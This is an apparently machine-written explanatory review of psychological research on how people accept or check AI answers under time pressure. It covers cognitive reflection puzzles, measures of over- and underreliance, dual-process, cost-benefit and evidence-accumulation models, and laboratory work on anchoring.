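# Mental shortcuts and AI answers under time pressure

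## Quick answers, mental shortcuts and time limits: the basic ideas

AI systems can give people a finished answer in seconds, often faster than anyone could check it. Psychologists and computer scientists study what people do with such answers when they are short of time, and how often people are right to accept them. Shaw and Nave (2026) recreated this situation in an experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants read a short puzzle during a thirty-second countdown and could use a ChatGPT window on the same page. If they asked about the puzzle, ChatGPT gave a confident answer with a brief rationale. Hidden instructions determined at random whether that answer was right or wrong, so its accuracy depended little on the model's own ability to solve puzzles.

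Suppose the person asks, reads the reply and has ten seconds left. That is enough time to copy the answer, and perhaps enough to test it. Shaw and Nave call adopting AI output with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender". A deadline might well make surrender more common, but it would not necessarily make people's answers worse, because about half of the chatbot's replies in this experiment are correct, and a person who copies one of those answers correctly.

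### Shortcuts, slow thinking and a puzzle that separates them

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that uses little information or effort to reach a judgment. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as processes that ignore part of the information. The classical view in psychology was that saving effort this way leads to more mistakes. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier treat this as a question to test case by case. "The assistant is usually right, so take its answer" is a heuristic in this sense because it ignores everything about the particular answer. How well it works depends on how often the assistant is right. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspect that people mostly form general rules about when to follow an AI and rarely think through each suggestion. Other shortcuts rely on a value or answer seen first (anchoring), how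 easily examples come to mind (availability), or how smoothly a text reads (fluency).

Deliberation is slow, effortful thinking that can check or replace a first answer. Checking an answer and working out a new one can take very different amounts of time. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), use the example of a maze. Finding out whether it has a way through may mean trying many paths, but if an AI draws a route, a person can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall. Few AI answers are so easy to check. When a system predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors that weighed most, a person can't confirm the prediction from the list. Thirty seconds may therefore be plenty of time to check one answer but too little to help with another. People also differ in how much they enjoy and seek out effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

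Dual-process theories distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call these Type 1 and Type 2 processes; many other writers call them System 1 and System 2. Recognising a teacher's face is fast, while finding the square root of 19,163 without a calculator is slow. On the account that Evans and Stanovich prefer, fast processes supply a default response, which stands unless slower reasoning overrides it. Rival accounts describe the relation between the two differently.

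Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three short puzzles that show whether a person has used slower reasoning. Each has a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that usually takes thought. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, because $1.10 splits neatly into a dollar and ten cents. But then the bat, at a dollar, would cost only 90 cents more than the ball. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

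Frederick had good evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first. On the test papers he found "10" crossed out next to "5", but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier, guessing that 92% of others would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Across 3,428 respondents, most of them students, the average score was 1.24 out of 3, and a third scored zero.

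The CRT requires some arithmetic as well as reflection, and many people who take part in online studies have already seen the original items. More importantly here, its puzzles are chosen because the first thought misleads, so they are a poor guide to how often first thoughts mislead in ordinary life. They also make the results of AI experiments harder to interpret. When Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong, it gave the tempting wrong answer, so someone who typed "10 cents" after reading it in the chat may have copied it or may have already believed it.

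### Two errors, and why agreement hides them

Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that older research on automation called these misuse and disuse, and argues that tests of AI use must score people both on catching errors and on leaving correct output alone. If a test scored only the errors caught, a person who rejected every answer would get a perfect score.

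The share of AI answers that people accept, often called the agreement rate, cannot replace either measure. In a hypothetical case, a system gives three people the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Person | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Agreement rate | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
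| Ben | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Carla | 60 | 20 | 80% | 25% | 100% |

All three agree with the system equally often. Ana accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Ben accepts four in five of the right answers and four in five of the wrong ones, as he would if he chose at random. Carla rejects only right answers. If every question has two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one, Ana ends with 100 correct, Ben with 68 and Carla with 60. Ben and Carla would each have scored 80 by accepting everything.

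Researchers do not always report both overreliance and underreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) selected 22 experiments because they measured whether reliance was appropriate (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*). Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance, while others used related measures. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports both errors. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

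That last figure is based on a narrower definition of overreliance, which counts only people who gave up a right answer. The broader definition counts every acceptance of a wrong answer, including by someone who had made the same mistake alone. Under the broad definition, the person who thought "10 cents" before opening the chat overrelied on the AI. The narrow definition excludes this case because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the person's first answer already matches the AI's. The same overlap inflates agreement rates, because people who know the answer agree with a correct system without relying on it.

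To use the narrow definition, researchers must collect a person's answer before showing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. This procedure measures reliance best, but it may also reduce it, because giving a first answer takes time and makes people think about the problem before they see the AI's solution. That is a drawback in studies of haste. Buçinca and colleagues class the procedure as a kind of cognitive forcing, their term for designs that make people think before they can accept an answer.

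Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by whether the answer turned out to be right. They imagine a task on which people are right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to the AI is acting sensibly, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. They would rather ask whether the person deferred when the AI could be expected to do better. That is a fair standard for blaming or praising someone's policy, but the number of wrong answers accepted still shows how much harm was done. Overreliance in the sense of accepting wrong answers doesn't imply that the person was careless.

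### Measuring a partial shift toward advice

Many judgments are numbers, and people can move part of the way toward advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the person stayed at 40 and 1 if they switched to 60. If the first guess had been 60, the weight would be undefined because the denominator would be zero, and a final answer of 60 could mean that the person followed the advice or ignored it. Researchers drop such cases, which made up 2.33% of the answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice. Occasionally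 people overshoot the advice, and researchers commonly record those weights as 1, as in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight people gave to advice was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. So people generally lean toward their own estimate, even though averaging two independent and well-meant estimates usually improves accuracy.

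An average weight, like an agreement rate, can mislead. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) note in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a person who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. In their own experiment, 89 people judged the mix of two colours with a machine's help, and most did compromise. The weight also doesn't show whether moving toward the advice improved the estimate. Going from 40 to 50 helps if the jar holds 55 coins but hurts if it holds 35. The measure suits estimates much better than puzzles, because someone choosing between answers of 10 cents and 5 cents has no reason to settle on 7.5.

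### Three kinds of time limit

Time pressure means a limit that leaves people less time than they would choose to take. Writers on AI use "time limit" for at least three arrangements, only two of which can create time pressure directly.

The simplest time limit is a deadline for each decision, like Shaw and Nave's thirty seconds per puzzle. Time saved on one item can't be used on the next. Results also depend on how unfinished items are scored. Shaw and Nave marked them wrong, so a drop in accuracy under their deadline reflects both poorer thinking and unfinished items.

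A tight limit on the total time for a long task works differently. An analyst with an hour to finish a report that uses twenty AI answers can spend fifteen minutes on the one that looks odd and accept the rest without checking them. The pressure affects what people choose to check. They may check too little, or check the wrong things, without having to rush any particular decision.

An enforced minimum wait prevents a quick response, but it creates no time pressure unless it uses up part of a fixed total time. The wait can come before or after the AI's answer appears. Buçinca and colleagues had one group look at a picture of a meal for thirty seconds before the AI's suggestion appeared, with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image. People therefore had time to form their own view first. When the wait begins after the answer appears, people have time to examine it, but they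 already have it in mind.

Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, directly compared a deadline with a wait, without any AI. They gave 598 people six CRT-style puzzles with either no limit, a thirty-second deadline or a one-minute wait before answering. Their regression estimates put correct answers at about 43% with no limit, 36% with the deadline and 49% with the wait. The difference between the deadline and the wait is solid, but the difference between each of them and no limit is only marginal when analyzed person by person. The deadline produced more wrong answers, but not more of the tempting ones. This looks more like confusion than intuition, which complicates the idea that haste simply makes people rely on fast thinking. About 95% of answers under the deadline arrived in time, so thirty seconds may have been little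 or no constraint for many people.

### Displayed and requested answers

People see a displayed answer whether or not they ask for it, like a summary at the top of a page of search results. A requested answer appears only if they consult the system. Buçinca and colleagues tested both on the same task, in which participants chose a low-carbohydrate substitute for one ingredient of a meal. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, while others had to click a button to see it. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people had to open a chat and ask a question, which takes longer than a click.

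A deadline could affect displayed and requested answers differently. A displayed answer takes no time to obtain, so a shorter deadline mainly reduces the time for checking it, and people would probably accept more answers, including wrong ones. When people have to request an answer, the deadline also affects whether they ask. They might ask less often, because opening the chat, typing and reading could take up half of a thirty-second limit, or more often, because asking may still be quicker than solving the puzzle. Theory alone can't show which effect is stronger. Shaw and Nave found that people opened the chat on 49.9% of trials with the deadline and 53.9% without it, a small difference that could reflect two weak effects or two strong ones that nearly cancel out.

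An acceptance rate also means something different when people choose whether to ask the AI. If they request an answer on half of the items and adopt four in five of those answers, 40% of their answers come from the AI. If the AI's answer were shown on every item, the same willingness to adopt it would give 80%. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who trusted AI more opened the chat more often. An acceptance rate among askers therefore describes people already inclined to accept, and a deadline that discourages some of them from asking can change the rate even if no one's willingness to accept an answer changes.

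## What theories of thinking predict about accepting an answer in a hurry

Psychologists' theories of why people accept an answer quickly lead to different predictions about deadlines. Some researchers think people accept a first answer without examining it through slower thinking. Others think people decide whether a check is worth the time, gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, or use a shortcut that works well when the source is good. Researchers developed most of these theories to explain how people treat their own thoughts and perceptions. Applying them to AI assumes that an answer on a screen affects people much as an answer that comes to mind does, which may be only partly true.

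### A first answer that stands unless something prompts doubt

Evans and Stanovich defend an account in which a fast default answer stands unless slower thinking intervenes, much like the one Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Other dual-process theorists, such as Steven Sloman, suppose that fast and slow thinking run side by side and compete. A short deadline may expire before slow thinking begins if something has to prompt it, but only interrupts it if both kinds of thinking start together.

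If an AI's answer takes the place of the default, the obvious prediction is that people in a hurry will accept more AI answers, both right and wrong, because they check fewer of them. Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory builds on this account and treats AI as a third system alongside fast and slow thinking.

The psychologist Valerie Thompson argues that whether people reconsider an answer depends on the feeling of rightness, the degree to which the first solution that comes to mind feels right. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, liken this kind of self-monitoring to a thermostat, which registers the temperature in the background and signals the furnace when necessary. Researchers study the feeling with a two-response procedure, in which people give their first answer, rate how right it feels, and then reconsider. People spend little time rethinking and rarely change their answers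 when the feeling is strong, but they think for longer and change their answers more often when it is weak.

The feeling that an answer is right depends on cues that may have little to do with accuracy. Answers that come to mind quickly tend to feel right whether or not they are. Most of the evidence for this is correlational, but some experimenters have varied the delay between a problem and a proposed solution, which is similar to waiting for a chatbot to reply. An AI reply that appears at once in smooth prose might feel right for the same reason and go unchecked. On this view, advice to think carefully will do little for a person who feels no doubt.

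People have some sense of their own mistakes. Ackerman and Thompson describe experiments, some with the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which people felt more strongly that they had made an error after a wrong answer than after a right one. The experimenters gave them no chance to change the answer, so it is unclear whether the feeling would have led them to try again.

Something must also make people stop rethinking. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, identifies two problems with the older view that people set a target, say 80% confidence, and think until they reach it. People are usually less confident in slow answers than in quick ones, but if they always stopped at their target, they would be about equally confident however long they had taken. A person with a fixed target would also never stop thinking if a problem was too hard for them to reach it.

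In Ackerman's alternative, the Diminishing Criterion Model, people settle for less confidence as time passes and stop altogether at some time limit. In experiments she published in 2014, people rated their confidence every fifteen seconds while they worked on word puzzles. Their confidence generally rose as they worked, but they ended up less confident in slow answers than in quick ones. Ackerman and Thompson report final confidence as low as 20%, even when people could answer "I don't know".

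A person might demand 90% confidence in an answer during the first ten seconds, 70% after thirty seconds and 50% after a minute. If an AI answer seems 60% likely to be right, this person would not accept it at ten seconds but would after a minute, even without learning anything new about it. Extra time can therefore lead people to accept an answer as well as to correct it. A deadline would presumably make the required confidence start lower or fall faster.

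In Ackerman's 2026 experiments, 596 people could opt out of each question by choosing "don't know", "skip" or "help", depending on the version. How often they opted out varied with the task and other conditions, but they did so at about the same level of confidence, regardless of the wording or how long they had been thinking. If consulting an AI is like pressing "help", people would ask when their confidence drops below a fairly fixed level, and would seldom ask when a wrong answer feels right.

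Ackerman's older data fit this. On word puzzles without a tempting wrong answer, people opted out about 25% of the time, and 55% of the answers they submitted were correct. On the Cognitive Reflection Test they opted out just 7% of the time, although only about 35% of their answers were correct. But Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chat on about half of their trials, on similar puzzles. Asking a chatbot is less embarrassing than giving up, and it may produce an answer, so the two choices are probably only partly comparable.

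### Correct answers that arrive at once

If people could solve tricky problems only by slow thinking, a tight deadline would remove nearly all the correct answers. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tested this with two kinds of problem. In the first, a stereotype conflicts with the odds. For example, an event has 995 IT technicians and five boxers, and people must decide which of the two a randomly picked person is, given that the person is described as strong. The description suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour a technician. In the second, people judge whether a conclusion follows logically when its believability suggests the opposite answer.

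Bago and De Neys used the two-response procedure and did what they could to keep slow thinking out of the first response. They had a separate group simply read the problems and click on an option, which took just under three seconds on average, and then set a three-second deadline for the first answer. In some experiments people also had to remember a pattern of four dots while they answered. Over four experiments, the two answers to the conflict problems fell into this pattern:

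| First answer, then final answer | Stereotype problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The most common outcome was a wrong first answer that people kept, as Evans and Stanovich would expect. But when the final answer was right, people had usually given it the first time (in 74.8% of cases for the stereotype problems and 87.6% for the logic problems). Neither the deadline nor the memory task made correct first answers less common. People also gave them quickly and with high confidence, so lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation.

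The table also shows that people's answers improved little when they reconsidered them without time pressure. Counting both the wrong answers they corrected and the right answers they changed to wrong ones, the net gain was about 7 percentage points on the stereotype problems and 2 on the logic problems. That is a bad sign for any plan to improve decisions merely by giving people more time. However, these people had already committed to an answer and had received no new information about it. Someone who spends the extra time checking an AI's source might gain more.

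Later work applied the same procedure to the bat-and-ball puzzle. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) used seven studies to challenge the view that people reach the correct answer by correcting an intuition. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, people worked through fifty standard and control versions of the puzzle, and most of their answers, both initial and considered, stayed wrong throughout. The few who learned to correct themselves could apply the solution immediately. So some people get the right answer at once, some learn to get it, and many still get it wrong despite practice and time to think.

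In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) concludes from results like these that there is no solid basis for assuming that intuition cannot produce some answers. He also argues that if only slow thinking could produce the better answer, it would be hard to explain how people know when to start deliberating. Bago and De Neys suggest instead that a problem can prompt several intuitions at once, and that their relative strength determines the outcome. They cite studies in which people who gave the tempting wrong answer took longer and felt less sure when that answer conflicted with logic.

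This revision substantially changes the prediction for AI answers. Seeing a wrong answer would strengthen the wrong intuition, but a person with a strong correct intuition could still resist it within seconds. Hurry would do the most harm to people who can find the right answer only by working it out, and might do little harm to experienced professionals working on familiar cases.

### Objections to dividing thinking in two

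Some critics reject the division of thinking into two systems. Evans and Stanovich quote Keren and Schul, who argued in 2009 that two-system theories lack conceptual clarity and rest on insufficient evidence. Keren and Schul's main complaint was that the supposed marks of each system, such as being fast, unconscious and automatic, don't reliably occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) make the same complaint more sharply in *The Insidious Number Two*. They argue that no one has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability fall into two clusters, and that researchers should abandon the scheme.

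Some of their counterexamples are hard to dismiss. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an online essay that summarises them, gives the case of a skilled typist, who doesn't consciously monitor each keystroke but never starts typing without intending to. The bat-and-ball puzzle is another. People can't help thinking of 10 cents, so the answer is uncontrolled, but it comes to mind only because they mean to solve the puzzle. An answer shown on a screen may differ, since people can read it without intending to answer anything.

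Evans and Stanovich concede much of this. They consider speed typical of Type 1 thinking but not essential to it. They define Type 2 thinking by its use of working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information, and by the ability it gives people to consider hypothetical possibilities without confusing them with reality. Together with Pennycook, De Neys and Thompson, they replied to Melnikoff and Bargh that a dual-process theory needs only one defining distinction. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a feature unrelated to any other can't generate predictions, and that their opponents still describe one kind of thinking as fast and the other as slow in their own papers.

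If speed doesn't define either kind of thinking, as the critics argue, a deadline in an experiment can't cleanly switch one of them off. A hurried mistake also need not be an intuitive one, as Bilancini and colleagues found with their thirty-second limit. De Neys cites one meta-analysis of choices between selfish and generous acts, which found that limiting deliberation raised generous choices by only 3.1% on average. The dual-process account remains useful for describing how first answers survive, but it supports much weaker predictions about the effect of a particular time limit.

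### When a check is worth its cost

A person who accepts an AI's answer without checking it may have failed to think or may have decided that checking wasn't worth it. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue for the second view, saying that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI. They support this with maze experiments.

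A simplified rule captures the main idea. A person should check an answer when

(1 − believed accuracy) × chance of spotting an error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose a person believes the AI is right 90% of the time, would spot half of its errors by checking, and would lose 10 points by acting on a wrong answer. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 points on average. When the person has time to spare, the time a check takes could earn 0.3 points elsewhere, so they check. In a hurry, that time could earn 0.8 points elsewhere, so they accept the answer without checking. If they believed the AI was right 98% of the time, a check would be worth only 0.1 points, and they would skip it in both cases.

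With these numbers, the deadline changes the behaviour only of people who think the AI is between 84% and 94% accurate. People with lower estimates check even when rushed, and those with higher estimates wouldn't have checked anyway. An experiment could therefore find no effect of time pressure because its participants trusted the AI completely, or because they hardly trusted it at all. Higher stakes would also make some people check despite the deadline. If an error lost them 20 points instead of 10, the person who believes the AI is 90% accurate would check even when rushed.

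Hurry can also lower the chance of spotting an error. If a rushed check catches a quarter of the errors instead of half, its value falls to 0.25 points, less than the 0.3 points lost by checking even when there is no hurry. A clear explanation would make checking more worthwhile, but only if it makes errors easier to find. During an enforced wait, people can't proceed anyway, so checking takes effort but doesn't delay them. On this account, waits should help most when the material needed for a check is already on the screen.

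In the hurried case above, accepting everything is the better policy even though it means some overreliance. It loses 1 point per answer on average, while checking loses 1.3, counting both the check and the errors it misses. Under the same rule, however, mistaken trust leads to bad decisions. Someone who believes the answers are 98% accurate when they are 90% accurate will skip a check worth 0.5 points to save the 0.3 points it takes.

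The simplification ignores the risk that checking will lead someone to reject a right answer, and the effort of estimating the four quantities, which a hurried person can hardly do for each answer. People might instead follow a rough habit that gives similar results. The account's predictions would then be less precise, because a habit formed without time pressure may persist under a deadline, when it should change.

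### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two options as a noisy accumulation of evidence. The running total of evidence moves between two thresholds, one for accepting the AI's answer and one for rejecting it, and the person decides when it reaches either one. The total varies at random but tends to move in one direction. Its average speed and direction, called the drift, reflect how clearly the evidence favours one option. The distance between the thresholds reflects caution, and the starting point reflects any lean toward an option before the person has considered the evidence.

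Researchers mostly fit the model to quick perceptual judgments, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving, so using it for reading and reasoning stretches it. Its advantage is that it gives exact probabilities. For an AI answer that the evidence tells against, the chance of accepting it is

P(accept) = (e^(−2vz/s²) − e^(−2va/s²)) / (1 − e^(−2va/s²))

where v is the drift away from the AI's answer, s is the amount of noise, a is the separation between the thresholds, and z is the distance from the starting point to the threshold for accepting.

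If the drift and the noise are both 1 and the separation is 2, a neutral start puts z at 1. The probability that noise alone leads the person to accept the wrong answer is then (e^(−2) − e^(−4)) / (1 − e^(−4)), or about 12%. If seeing the AI's answer first moves the starting point to 65% of the way from the rejecting boundary to the accepting one, z is 0.7 and the probability rises to 23%.

A hurried person needs less evidence, which narrows the separation, say to 1. The wrong answer now wins 27% of the time from a neutral start and 42% from the start 65% of the way towards it. The time saved is large, since the average decision from a neutral start takes less than a third as long. The same formula with the drift reversed gives the results for an AI answer that is right:

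| | Unhurried (separation 2) | Hurried (separation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong answer, neutral start | 12% | 27% |
| Accepts a wrong answer, start 65% of the way to it | 23% | 42% |
| Rejects a right answer, neutral start | 12% | 27% |
| Rejects a right answer, start 65% of the way to it | 6% | 16% |

Here, the hurried person accepts more wrong answers and rejects more right ones, because noise determines more of the decisions. By contrast, if people accept an answer by default unless they have time to question it, hurried people should accept more answers of both kinds. The head start toward the AI's answer lowers accuracy when the AI is wrong and raises it somewhat when the AI is right. With these numbers, the head start helps the unhurried person overall if the AI is right more than about 65% of the time, and the hurried person if it is right more than about 57% of the time.

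More time helps only if the drift is toward the correct answer. When an AI argues persuasively for a wrong answer, the evidence as the person sees it may favour accepting. Thinking more carefully about that evidence then makes the error more likely. With a drift of 1 toward accepting and a neutral start, widening the separation from 1 to 2 raises acceptance of the wrong answer from 73% to 88%.

In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis, van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes, with advice attributed to an AI or a human expert that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The advice worked mainly by shifting the starting point of the decision process, and people leaned further toward agreement under time pressure. But when they had enough time, people who received the poorer AI advice leaned against it. Time pressure reduced that aversion without increasing reliance on the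 better AI advice. So hurry may sometimes reduce a prejudice against AI rather than create blind trust.

*A race to belief* (2025) reports almost the opposite mechanism. Its participants showed almost no initial lean between AI and human informants, and differences in drift explained most of their preferences. They favoured AI on questions of knowledge and people on social questions. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing whom to trust is a different task from judging an image with a verdict shown beside it. Seeing an answer could bias people toward it from the start, even if they have no general lean toward AI.

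Telling these explanations apart requires response times as well as choices. From a neutral start, halving the drift (weaker evidence) raises acceptance of the wrong answer from 12% to 27%, and halving the separation (lower standards) has the same effect. But the person with weak evidence takes four times as long on average as the person with low standards. In X-ray experiments reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), people took longer to respond when they believed the advice came from an algorithm. Greater caution or weaker evidence could explain the delay.

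The model's flexibility is also a weakness, because if hurry can move the starting point as well as the thresholds, some combination will fit almost any pair of acceptance rates. Researchers have also proposed versions in which the thresholds move closer together over time, much like Ackerman's diminishing criterion. The basic version does not explain a decision to ask the AI, so for requested answers it needs an additional rule, such as having the person ask when the point has moved around for a while without getting near either threshold.

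### When copying is a good shortcut

Gerd Gigerenzer and others who share his view call a heuristic ecologically rational when it fits the environment in which people use it. By that standard, a person in a hurry who copies a usually reliable source may be making a sensible choice.

Checking an AI's answers can produce a lower score than copying them. If an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 90 right, someone who copies every answer scores 90. Someone who checks every answer, catches half of the AI's errors, and mistakenly rejects one in ten of its right answers scores 81 + 5 = 86, after much more work. To do better than copying, the checker must wrongly reject fewer than about one in eighteen of the right answers. If the AI gets only 60 right, the same checker scores 54 + 20 = 74, well above the copier's 60.

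People have more reason to copy a good source when they are in a hurry. Someone who rushes a check is likely to miss more errors and flag more correct answers as wrong, while copying works as well in two seconds as in two minutes. On the ecological view, people under time pressure might therefore do better by relying on the AI more, a possibility that is easy to miss if accepting its answers is seen as mere laziness.

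Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues that someone bidding for a four-bedroom house can reasonably start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust for the extra room. Collins prefers to call anchoring a heuristic that can backfire in some environments. Following an AI's estimate could be sensible for the same reason. Some researchers defend adjusting from an anchor as the best use of limited thinking time.

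Much depends on whether people can tell which environment they are in. An AI that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time on some type of question, and a person who has learned to trust it on easy questions may trust it as much on that type. Feedback could correct this, but people often never find out that an answer they copied was wrong. The theory also risks explaining too much, because after the fact someone can nearly always describe an environment in which a bad shortcut would have worked. To test the theory, researchers have to specify beforehand how reliable the source is and what people know about it.

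### Where the predictions part

The best way to tell the theories apart is to look at how often people accept the AI's right answers. If hurry only suppresses second thoughts or makes checking not worth the time, people should accept more of them. If hurry makes people decide on less evidence, they should reject more of them, unless the displayed answer's influence grows enough to compensate. Readers can't tell these possibilities apart if a study reports only how many wrong answers people accepted.

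The predictions below concern a deadline tight enough to matter and, unless stated otherwise, an AI that is usually right.

| Theory | Displayed answers in a hurry | Requested answers in a hurry | Extra time | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast default with possible deliberation | People accept more answers, right and wrong, especially fluent ones | People ask when their own answer feels weak, and seldom when a wrong one feels right | Helps if something prompts doubt; otherwise the first answer stands | People rethink answers that feel right as often as answers that feel doubtful |
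| Costs and benefits of checking | People check less, unless the stakes are high or a check takes a glance | People ask more if asking is quicker than solving, and less if it is slower | Helps when it makes checks cheaper or better | Stakes and the cost of checking have no effect on how often people accept wrong answers |
| Evidence accumulation | People accept more wrong answers and, unless the head start grows, reject more right ones | The basic model gives no prediction without a rule for asking | Reduces both errors if the evidence points to the truth, and adds errors if it misleads | No change in caution, drift or starting point fits both the choices and the response times |
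| Ecological rationality | People copy a reliable source more, with little loss of accuracy or even a gain | People ask sources that have served them well, mainly where they know little | Adds little if the AI is better than the person, and more if it is worse | People who know an AI's record copy a poor one as readily as a good one |

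## Laboratory research on anchoring, availability and fluency

The theories make different predictions about what hurried people do with an AI's answer, and they don't settle how reading an answer changes a person's own thinking. Laboratory research on anchoring, availability and fluency (the effects of what people see first, recall easily and read smoothly) suggests several ways it could. Most of this research is older than chatbots, and little of it tested people under a deadline. The basic effects have mostly replicated, but claims about what makes them stronger or weaker, which matter most to someone in a hurry, have held up much less well.

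### The pull of a number

Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 when it landed on 65. That 20-point difference was more than a third of the 55-point difference between the two irrelevant numbers. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

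Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial number and adjust it, but usually not far enough. The starting point can also be a person's own unfinished calculation. The researchers gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. The median guess for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 was 512. For the same numbers in descending order it was 2,250, presumably because the first few multiplications give a larger result. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show how much it affected their estimates.

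The basic anchoring effect is reliable. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated three earlier experiments with 657 people in total and found robust anchoring (*Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, 2024).

An AI's estimate usually contains some information, unlike a number from a spun wheel, so a person who moves toward it may be learning from it. Anchoring in the strict sense is only the part of the movement that a worthless number would also have caused. The weight of advice, which measures how far people move toward an estimate, includes both learning and anchoring. To separate them, researchers would have to show some people the AI's estimate and show others the same number from a source those people knew was random.

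Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain why people overestimate the chance that a series of things will all go right. People preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to a bet on a single draw with a 50% chance. They seem to have started from the 90% and adjusted too little. An AI answer that depends on ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, has only about a 60% chance of getting them all right. A hurried reader who checks one step and finds it sound might well overestimate that chance.

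People also set ranges that are too narrow when they estimate an uncertain number. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but the true value fell outside them about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this partly to people starting from their best guess and not moving far enough from it. Someone who sets a range around an AI's estimate may make the same mistake while believing they have allowed for the AI being wrong.

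### Why people stop too soon

Whether extra time would help depends on why estimates end up too close to the anchor. Epley and Gilovich, in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), studied anchors that people generate themselves. Many Americans estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, for example, start from 212°F, know that the answer must be lower, and work downward until they reach a temperature that seems plausible. If anything between 150°F and 190°F seems plausible, they stop near 190°F. Epley and Gilovich had already shown in *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) that such adjustments tend to be too small. They compared people who started from different values and also checked estimates against the right answers.

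On this account, anything that cuts adjustment short should leave people closer to the anchor. Epley and Gilovich reported that people adjusted less when they were under time pressure, distracted or drunk, and more when they were paid for accuracy.

For years psychologists thought that anchoring works differently when the anchor comes from someone else, as an AI's answer does. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich found that people who described their thinking mentioned adjustment only when they had produced the anchor themselves. When the number came from an experimenter, money and warnings usually made no difference.

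Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack explained anchoring with a theory called selective accessibility. To decide whether the average German car costs more or less than some high price, a person first considers whether it might cost that much, which brings Mercedes and BMWs to mind. These examples are still in mind when the person makes an estimate, so the estimate is high. In an experiment they published in 2000, people who had considered a high price recognised words associated with expensive cars faster than people who had considered a low one.

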